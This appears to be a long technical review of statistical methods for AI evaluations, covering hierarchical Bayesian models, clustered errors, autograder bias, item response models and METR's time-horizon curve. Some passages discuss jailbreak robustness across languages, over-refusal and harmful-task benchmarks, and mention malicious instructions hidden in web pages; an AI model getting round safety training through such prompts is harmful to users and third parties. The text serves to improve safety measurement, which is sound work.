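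Luettgau and colleagues compare a single standard error with the model's 95% interval, which is nearly twice as wide by construction, when they say that ordinary standard errors are much narrower and can lead to overconfidence. The textbook 95% intervals run from 44.2% to 49.8% and from 83.1% to 84.9%, practically the same as the hierarchical ones, because with this many questions partial pooling changes almost nothing within each domain. This version also treats questions in a domain as independent, although one of the reasoning benchmarks, RACE-H, asks several questions about each passage.

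The second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Conventional t-tests favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000, a data science programming benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The hierarchical model also favoured GPT-4o on both, with intervals of 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o on DS-1000, and 75–78% and 80–83% on BoolQ. These intervals also show that the gap is larger on DS-1000.

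In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two systems perform equally well if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be risky in safety work because a developer could pass by collecting little data. Suppose an older system succeeds on 15 of 100 tasks and a new one on 3 of 20. Their intervals run from about 9% to 23% and from 5% to 36%, so they count as equivalent under this rule, though the new system could be far more capable. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), another AISI paper, describes a better rule. The analyst decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that range.

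The third analysis uses 11,650 runs by four AI systems on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Each system tried each task about ten times at a given setting. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved. Luettgau and colleagues therefore compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, in which each combination of system, task and reasoning effort has its own success rate:

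θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the rate predicted from the system, the task and the reasoning effort, and φ controls how closely the actual rates cluster around p. Runs that share a rate have a correlation of 1/(φ + 1). The beta-binomial model had the better WAIC. In its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini on tasks at all three difficulty levels but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones.

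The beta-binomial model also outperformed a null model without reasoning effort, which Luettgau and colleagues take as evidence that effort matters. But the null model was binomial, so the two models differ in their likelihood as well as in whether they include effort. The estimates for o3-mini and o1 are more direct evidence about effort.

All three analyses use public benchmarks, as the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web summary points out. They demonstrate the method but don't settle a real decision about risk.

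### Which checks the framework runs

Luettgau and colleagues report no posterior predictive checks. They recommend prior predictive checks to judge the prior, but mention posterior predictive checks only as "not covered here". They list posterior predictive checks among tests of convergence, but convergence tests have a different purpose, which is to show whether the sampling algorithm has explored the posterior properly. A model that describes the data badly can pass all of them.

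The software does more than the paper. HiBayES's *Checkers* page lists these checks on predictions, alongside five on convergence and sampling:

| Check | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | Stores 1,000 simulations from the prior | No verdict |
| Prior predictive plot | Plots data simulated from the prior | User, by eye |
| Posterior predictive plot | Plots 500 simulations from the fitted model with the real data | User, by eye |
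| Leave-one-out score | Flags observations for which the calculation is unreliable | Software |
| WAIC | Reports the value | No verdict |

The posterior predictive plot is a density plot by default. If the analyst plots individual passes and failures, the graph can show little beyond the overall pass rate, which the fitted model already matches. Plotting successes per task would be much more informative. The sample configuration in HiBayES's *Getting Started* guide doesn't include the posterior predictive plot. It runs two convergence checks and a prior predictive plot, and it turns off the request for the user's approval so that the analyst can look at the plot later.

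Users can add their own pass/fail checks. For GAIA, an obvious test quantity is the number of tasks solved on every run or on none. WAIC shows that the beta-binomial model predicts better than the other two models, and this check would show whether it reproduces the pattern that motivated the model.

### Three successes in twenty attempts

Suppose a system succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts at dangerous tasks, and the limit is 25%. With a uniform prior and independent attempts, the posterior is Beta(4, 18). The chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is

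Pr(θ > 0.25 | y) = 1 − F(0.25; 4, 18) = 0.19,

where F is the cumulative Beta distribution. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use this formula for each prompt separately.

The 20 attempts might instead be five tries at each of four tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between tries at the same task. The design effect is then 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 3, so the attempts carry as much information as 20/3, or about 6.7, independent ones. Dividing the successes and failures by 3 gives 1 success and 5.7 failures. The posterior becomes Beta(2, 6.7), and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 39%. Under a policy that tolerates a 20% chance, the risk would be acceptable in the first analysis but not in the second, though the observed rate is 15% in both.

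| Assumption about attempts | Prior | Chance that the true rate exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal approximation | None | 11% |
| Independent | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 15% |
| Independent | Uniform | 19% |
| Correlation 0.25 within tasks | Uniform | 32% |
| Correlation 0.5 within tasks | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 30% |
| Correlation 0.5 within tasks | Uniform | 39% |

The effective sample size is an approximation. If all three successes came from one task, a full beta-binomial model with the correlation fixed at 0.5 and a uniform prior on the average rate gives 33%.

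A posterior predictive check on the ratio of the variance to the mean of successes per task would reveal the correlation. If one task accounts for all three successes, the ratio is 3, and only about 0.7% of data sets simulated under independence reach that value. The number of tasks with no success, which worked well with twenty prompts, is a poor test quantity here. About 23% of simulated data sets have at least three such tasks, often because they contain few successes overall.

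The variance check can also miss the problem. With a true rate of 15%, a correlation of 0.5 and three successes in total, all three would fall on one task about 60% of the time. The other 40% or so of the time, they would be spread over two or three tasks, and the check would show nothing unusual.

The average over tasks may not be the right quantity either. If all 3 successes came from one task's 5 tries, a separate Beta posterior for that task gives a 96% chance that its rate exceeds 25%. Kher and colleagues report both the average and the number of prompts whose rates exceed a limit. If one of the four tasks alone could cause serious harm, evaluators should compare that task's rate with the limit.

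### Simpler error bars

Most evaluators use simpler methods than a hierarchical model. For 3 successes in 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of 8.0 percentage points and a 95% interval from −0.6% to 30.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval instead for independent results, because it keeps its stated coverage in small samples. For the same data, it runs from 5% to 36%.

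Neither interval accounts for repeated tries at the same task. In 2024, Miller brought clustered standard errors into AI evaluation from the social sciences. For each pair of results in the same group, here a task, the method adds the product of their residuals to the usual variance. If all three successes come from one task, the residuals within each task tend to have the same sign, and the standard error rises to 13 points. Averaging each task's tries first, as Miller advises for repeated answers, gives a standard error of 15 points. The resulting normal interval, from −14% to 44%, is hardly usable.

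With so few groups, the data contain little information about how groups differ. In the simulations where Bowyer and colleagues found clustered intervals unreliable, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model that included the tasks was accurate at every sample size. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model, so the test favoured it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used real results from benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, sometimes from 100 templates and sometimes from only 10. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about as wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. In another test,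 Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software repository. Resampling whole repositories gave 0% coverage because there was only one to resample.

Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and multiplies the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on GSM-Symbolic. But coverage fell as low as 76% when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so the corrected intervals may be unreliable for safety evaluations that allow an attacker many tries.

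An evaluator with four tasks could borrow a correlation in the same way, but would need to choose the source carefully. In Qiu's data, the correlation was about 0.74 for variants of a template and 0.04 for programming tasks from one repository. For the 3 successes in 20, the first value would reduce the effective sample size to about 5 and the second to about 17.

The design-effect formula doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation. Qiu grouped the problems in another mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and level, and the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But the variation arose because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one draw to the next. When Qiu held the mix constant, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage.

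### Bias in automated graders

A pass rate also depends on the grader, which is often another AI system, called an autograder. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes evidence that autograders tend to favour longer answers and answers from systems in their own family. Running the evaluation more times doesn't remove these biases.

Dubois and colleagues model it together with the ability of the system under test. For answers marked from 1 to 10, they assume an underlying continuous score,

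score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system,

and estimate the cut-off points that divide it into ten marks. The grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, so the gap between them is 2β₁. To look for favouritism, they add a coefficient for each combination of grader and system. With many graders, they use partial pooling: each grader's leniency comes from a distribution for its type, human or automated. They compare these models by leave-one-out scores or WAIC.

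Dubois and colleagues use simulated data in all their examples, so the examples show what the method can detect but don't measure how biased real autograders are. One example measures agreement between graders with Krippendorff's α, a standard measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The observed value was below zero. When they removed each grader's estimated leniency from the simulated marks, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was systematic. To show uncertainty, they plotted the observed α beside values simulated from the fitted model. The plot also serves as a posterior predictive check with α as the test quantity.

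A biased grader can matter as much as correlated attempts. Suppose an autograder misses one in five successes and never counts a failure as a success. A true success rate of 25% would then appear as 20%. With 3 recorded successes in 20 independent attempts, the chance that the true rate exceeds the 25% limit is 37%, compared with 19% if the grader makes no errors.

Estimating the bias requires human marks for some of the same answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that high agreement with humans does not justify analysing an autograder's marks directly. In simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest at "almost perfect" agreement for many numerical measures. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the autograder's bias from a small set of human marks and corrects the overall result. The accompanying software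 does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human marks.

Running the autograder again does not reliably catch its mistakes, because it may repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore models repeated verdicts with a beta-binomial distribution and estimates the correlation between them.

### The objection that hierarchical models add assumptions

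A hierarchical model replaces the assumption of independence with others that may also be wrong. The basic HiBayES model assumes that domain effects follow a normal distribution on the logit scale. If an AI system is weak at most dangerous tasks but very good at one kind, that exception is improbable under this distribution. Shrinkage then pulls its estimate towards the lower estimates for the other tasks, which can lead a safety test to understate a dangerous capability.

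The prior on σ controls how strong the pull is. In their first two analyses, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which gives 95% probability to values below 0.2. Near a rate of 50%, a difference of 0.1 logits is 2.5 percentage points. The observed gap between coding and reasoning was about 1.8 logits. Simulations from the prior would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 draws, so the prior fails the kind of predictive check that Luettgau and colleagues recommend.

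The prior did little harm in that analysis because there were thousands of questions. If a domain had only 20 questions, half of them answered correctly, and σ were 0.1, the domain's own result would get about 5% of the weight. The data can raise the estimate of σ, but two or three small domains provide little evidence about it. Luettgau and colleagues present HiBayES as particularly useful for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where its prior has the most influence.

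The beta-binomial model has a similar difficulty. Its prior for φ gives a probability of only about 10% to a correlation of 0.5 or more between runs. The prior for the success rate also matters, even with the correlation fixed. In the table for the 20 attempts, changing from a uniform prior to Beta(0.5, 0.5) lowers the chance of exceeding the limit by 4 percentage points when attempts are independent, and by 9 when the correlation is 0.5.

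The analyst must also decide which results to pool. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts automatically by similarity of meaning and gives every prompt in a group the same success rate. That assumption needs checking too, because a system can refuse two similarly worded prompts at very different rates. AISI's stopping software, described in *Knowing When to Stop*, can end an evaluation once the interval for overall performance is narrow enough, so any conclusion about the remaining tasks depends on the pooling assumption.

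These are good reasons to check a hierarchical model, but not to assume independence. Assuming independence fixes the variation between tasks at zero, which is a stronger assumption than a prior that allows some variation. Bowyer and colleagues also tried priors that didn't match the simulated data, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally covered the truth at least as often as the normal-theory ones.

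An analyst can also compare pooled and unpooled models instead of assuming that pooling is right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI systems help beginners with five biology tasks, compared two models that treated the tasks separately with two that used partial pooling. Leave-one-out scores favoured a pooled model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

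When a decision depends on a threshold, evaluators should fix the model and its main prior in advance, and also report the result under a wider prior for σ and a plausible range of correlations. They should check the highest-scoring domain separately by comparing its unpooled result with simulations from the fitted model. In the 20-attempt example, the chance of exceeding 25% is at least 30% under every prior considered when the correlation is 0.25 or 0.5, so none of these results would meet a policy limit of 20%.

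## Benchmark models with question difficulty

A pass rate counts every question equally, whether nearly every AI system can answer it or almost none can. When many systems take the same test, evaluators can fit an item response model to the pattern of answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each system is. These models come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities. The result describes an ability that nobody observes directly, instead of a share of correct answers.

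### The two-parameter logistic model

The two-parameter version gives the probability that system m answers question i correctly as

p_im = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_m − b_i))).

Here θ_m is the system's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a_i sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts commonly set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a system with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time and a system with ability −1 succeeds 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single answer distinguishes the two systems much better. If all questions share one discrimination, the formula becomes the one-parameter or Rasch model.

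The formula assumes that success on every question depends on one main ability, and that success becomes more likely as this ability rises. It also assumes local independence: once a system's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. Real benchmarks can break each assumption. Systems that are good at chemistry may be poor at law, a wrong answer key penalizes systems that answer correctly, and several questions may depend on the same passage.

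Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a version of the model that allows for guessing to more than 3,000 systems on five public benchmarks. Two systems that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the hard questions. To test the fitted difficulties on held-out systems, they compared the ability estimated from a short selection of questions with the ability estimated from all of them. On ARC, a science benchmark, the average error was 0.084 when they held out systems at random and 0.126 when they fitted the difficulties to systems released before May 2024 and tested later ones. Safety evaluations usually concern the newest systems, for which old difficulties are least accurate.

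*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter model to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safety training. It counts a safe response as correct, so θ measures robustness instead of skill, and it adds terms for the difficulty of each language and of each prompt in that language. The data are 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of AI systems in ten languages. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the configurations failed most often in English.

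Before fitting their model, Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden traits that explain the correlations between questions. The strongest factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next, above the ratio of 3 that they required. On a second set of prompts the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline. The fitted model also predicted responses in a language left out of the fit, although less accurately. But the 61 configurations include several sampling settings of the same 16 base systems. Configurations of the same system tend to fail on the same prompts, so they provide weaker evidence for a single trait than 61 independent systems would.

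### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, argues for related methods. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been included.

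The two standard errors can differ greatly. In the earlier twenty-prompt example, rerunning the same prompts would presumably give 10% again, so the standard error is close to zero for the fixed set but about 6.9 percentage points for the wider population of prompts.

Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 AI systems and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question more times narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a generalized linear mixed model narrows them further. Some pairs of systems differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

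A mixed model of this kind adds effects on the logit scale, here one for the system and one for the question. Its simplest form is a Rasch model with partial pooling of the difficulties. The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on its extra assumptions. NIST says that the mixed model's estimates agree with the simpler ones when it is "well specified", and that it provides "some means of checking these assumptions".

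One such check is to simulate results from the fitted model and count the questions that every system answers correctly. If the model assumes normally distributed difficulties but the benchmark consists mostly of very easy and nearly impossible questions, the real count will exceed the simulated counts. However, no check on the answers can show that the questions resemble a random sample from the population of interest. That depends on how the benchmark's creators wrote or chose the questions, and generalized accuracy has little meaning if the questions don't resemble such a sample.

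The mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The systems averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the tables task, but more between runs of the same question on the fallacies task. An evaluator who can run more tests should therefore write new questions about tables, while repeated runs would help more with fallacies. Difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the question writers' labels, so a developer who uses "expert-level" labels to describe a dangerous capability should check them against results.

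### Correlated residuals

Yen's Q3 is the standard check of local independence. For questions i and j, it is the correlation of their residuals across systems, where the result y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

Q3_ij = corr(y_im − p_im, y_jm − p_jm).

If two questions use the same passage, systems that misread it tend to miss both, and Q3 is positive. Li and colleagues report these values:

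| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile, adjusted | Share of pairs above 0.20, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% |

The cut-off of 0.20 is a rule of thumb. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* cites simulations by Christensen and colleagues in which no single cut-off suited every case, but 0.2 above the average correlation worked reasonably well. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the cut-off by simulation instead, because Q3 is biased in its samples of 48 answers. It simulates data sets in which local independence holds exactly, refits the model to each, and flags pairs in the real data whose Q3 is larger in magnitude than 95% of the simulated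 values. This is close to a posterior predictive check with Q3 as the test quantity, and the refitting accounts for using the same data to fit and check the model.

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well. I would rely less on the averages than they do, because small correlations add up in a long test.

If the residuals of TruthfulQA's 627 questions had equal variances and an average correlation of 0.011, the variance of their sum would be almost eight times its value under independence, by the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated runs. The true inflation may be smaller, since Q3 also reflects errors in the fitted curves. The table also excludes questions that Li and colleagues removed from the published benchmarks because they correlated poorly with the total score.

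Evidence from a larger mix of tests is less favourable. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 systems on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They compared six models of how hidden abilities might explain the answers, and pairs of questions remained correlated even under the best one. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base systems, which may explain some of the correlation. When they adjusted for such influences and ranked systems by general ability, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one system in the top 1% kept its place. Such errors matter most to evaluators who want to identify the most capable systems.

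Many analysts don't report any check of fit. MetaBench and TinyBenchmarks, two projects that use item response models to shorten benchmarks, published no fit statistics, and Li and colleagues later computed them. MetaBench's fit was acceptable or good on three of the five benchmarks, marginal on ARC and poor on TruthfulQA. TinyBenchmarks' fit was very poor on all five, which Li and colleagues attribute to its attempt to estimate up to 15 abilities from 395 systems.

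### Finding faulty questions

A misfit can also point to a fault in the benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 multiple-choice questions, using answers from 114 AI systems. Their formula adds a lower limit c_i and an upper limit d_i to the chance of matching the key:

p_im = c_i + (d_i − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_m − b_i))).

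They fitted each question's curve twice, once with the upper limit fixed at 1, so that very able systems nearly always match the answer key, and once with it fixed at 0, so that such systems almost never match it. They flagged the question if the second curve explained the answers better. The method follows the same principle as Kruschke's advice to include a suspected fault in the model and estimate it.

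Land and Bikel first dropped 1,822 questions, mostly because every system gave the same answer, then flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding subjective cases, 95% had a wrong key. The share of questions flagged varied widely, from 32% in one set of difficult chat comparisons to under 1% in most of the mathematics sets. In the five safety sets, which test whether a system prefers a proper refusal or a proper answer to a worse alternative, they flagged 164 of 3,158 questions, or about 5%.

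These precision figures rest on labels that GPT-5.4 assigned using the judgments of several strong systems. If strong systems share a misconception, they will all reject a correct key, and their answers alone cannot show whether the key is wrong or the systems are. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a queue for review. Simply counting how many of the ten best systems disagree with the key reached 91.5% precision in the top 200. The item response method also needs results from many systems. With 15 systems instead of 114, its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%. A safety team with results from only a few systems would lose little by counting disagreements instead.

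*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used related methods on nine benchmarks, and manual inspection confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. It cites an estimate that about 5% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Land and Bikel flagged only 5 of 1,296 questions in a multiple-choice version. The two rates are not directly comparable because converting the questions to multiple choice changes them, but a vague question can also escape detection when strong systems guess the intended answer. Wrong answer keys distort estimates most for the most capable systems, which lose marks for correct answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make those systems look safer than they are.

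### Scaffolds and the limits of more tasks

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that tracks its progress, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 29,923 runs by 54 AI systems using 13 scaffolds. It used generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to systems, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. Its statistical model is an extended Rasch model in which scaffolds, like questions, have their own effects.

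The reliability of a ranking is the share of variation in the scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For the underlying AI systems, with T tasks and C scaffolds, it is

V_S / (V_S + V_ST/T + V_SC/C + V_R/(TC)).

V_S is the variance between systems. V_ST measures how far systems differ in which tasks suit them, V_SC how far they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and V_R is the remaining variation. There is no term for a scaffold helping every system equally, because that leaves the ranking unchanged. As the number of tasks grows, V_ST/T and V_R/(TC) shrink towards zero, but V_SC/C stays the same. If V_SC equals V_S, reliability with unlimited tasks is 0.5 for one scaffold and 0.8 for four.

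Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of system and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying systems. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability for the underlying systems by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

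Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled ability estimates also agreed with rankings on four held-out benchmarks better than plain average scores did (average rank correlation 0.79 versus 0.46), although each comparison involved only 6 to 20 systems.

A developer who tests a product with its own scaffold can compare it fairly reliably with other products, but learns much less about what the underlying system could do with another scaffold. This matters for a safety claim because someone who misuses the system may well choose a different scaffold. Risk thresholds also usually apply to scores, not rankings, and the agent study found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

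### Good fit to the wrong quantity

Residual checks look for patterns that remain after the statistical model has accounted for ability. They cannot show that θ is the quantity the evaluators wanted to measure. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to 25 benchmarks, and all of them passed seven checks on the data and the fitting. But in ten benchmarks, question difficulties were far from evenly spread, so scores mostly reflected performance at particular difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues also proved that if a system improves only within a gap between question difficulties, no number of repeated runs can guarantee that the benchmark will detect the improvement.

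A more serious problem arises when the questions measure a different trait. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 AI systems. One of them, R-Judge, asks a system to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the system catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

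2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

That beats five of the 21 systems with valid results, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

An item response model could pass its checks on such data while measuring the wrong trait, although Wang and colleagues did not fit one. Suppose a test contained only unsafe records, and systems differed only in how readily they answer "unsafe". One trait would explain every result, the residuals would be independent, and success would rise with θ. The model would fit perfectly, but θ would measure that readiness rather than the ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. Adding harmless records would expose the problem, because systems that answer "unsafe" more readily would do worse on them, giving those records negative discriminations. If there were only a few harmless records, though, an analyst who routinely drops questions that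 correlate poorly with the total score could remove them and lose the evidence.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) guards against part of this by including tests of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, among its eight benchmarks. A system that refused every request would score well on harmful requests but badly on those tests.

AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't account for refusals, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B, a small system that correctly recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge, was the safest of 18 systems by this measure. Its AgentHarm result could reflect refusals, incompetence or both. If incompetence explained the differences between systems, a one-trait model might again fit well, but a system's more capable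 successor could look less safe without being more willing to do harm.

Comparing results with outside measures can help identify the trait, but it takes many systems. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and recognition of harmless records in R-Judge across seven systems, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 systems. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 systems (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this result supports using AgentHarm to measure that behaviour. It does not show that a high-scoring system is safe in other respects, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

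## METR's time-horizon curve

An item response model's ability scale has no natural unit. METR gives it one by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes. AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

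### How METR fits the curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. It combines 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from a collection called HCAST and five research engineering problems from RE-Bench. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and each run passes or fails. For each system METR then fits

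p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is calculated from the 50% horizon and the slope of the fitted curve, not measured separately. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be three hours. Thomas Kwa points out in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits that a system's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on very hard tasks, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately.

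METR chooses h and β to maximize a weighted log-likelihood. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To compute confidence intervals, METR resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refits the curve each time.

That resampling matters because runs of the same task are far from independent. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and in effect ran a predictive check. If runs were independent and a fitted logistic curve were right, about 60% of system-task pairs would give the same result on every run,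 but 83% did. They note that a curve can still describe average success correctly when runs are not independent.

### The regularization error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit. Its software had been maximizing 10 × log-likelihood − β² for each system. The β² term is a regularization penalty, which discourages extreme parameter values, and it made every curve too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

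The size and direction of the error depended on how well a system did on the suite's tasks. A strong system succeeds on most tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves the crossing towards even longer ones. For a weak system, flattening moves the crossing towards shorter tasks. The 80% horizons were too low for nearly all systems.

The penalty worked like a prior centred on a slope of zero, where task length would make no difference to success. Alexander Barry reached a related conclusion in a note that METR published later that month. Barry tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead, which in the limit gives every AI system the same slope. Predictions of held-out results kept improving as the pull grew stronger.

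### Failures on very short tasks

Barry's note looks for other faults of the same kind, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it had the longest horizon at the time. One fault is that the logistic curve gives AI systems almost no chance of failing tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes, but they occasionally do fail them.

Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on each of ten short tasks, and the system succeeds on nine. The log-likelihood of those results is −6.9, compared with −3.3 for a flatter curve that predicts 90%. The flatter curve will therefore fit better overall, even if it predicts results on longer tasks less well, as long as that lowers the log-likelihood by less than this difference.

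To measure the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The published horizons imply that the slope β rose from about 0.6 to about 1. The original and steeper curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict about 60% success. At 30 hours, the upper limit of the suite, the original curve predicts about 37% success and the steeper one less than 25%. METR had few tasks near that length and none beyond it, so results on tasks of a few minutes helped determine where the curve crossed 50%.

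A predictive check on the short tasks alone might miss this fault, because fitting those tasks has already flattened the curve. The resulting error appears on the long tasks, which are too few for a sensitive check.

### Alternative curves and held-out families

Barry tried about ten other ways to fit the data. One multiplied every predicted probability by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared error instead of maximizing likelihood, or followed local averages without assuming any formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems were generally less sensitive to the choice of method.

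Barry compared the curves using leave-one-family-out errors, which measure a curve's error in predicting one AI system's results on a whole task family when those results are left out of the fit. Leaving out one task at a time would be too lenient, because a near-copy of the task could remain in the fit. Leaving out the whole family tests prediction on a new kind of task, which matters if the horizon is supposed to describe more than the suite itself.

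The logistic curve with one common slope had the lowest prediction error on both of Barry's measures, though several others, including METR's standard curve, were close. Barry's explanation is that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit. Nguyen and Fithian later found that a common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 held-out scores. For Opus 4.6, the common-slope curve gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours, some 30% below the standard curve's estimate.

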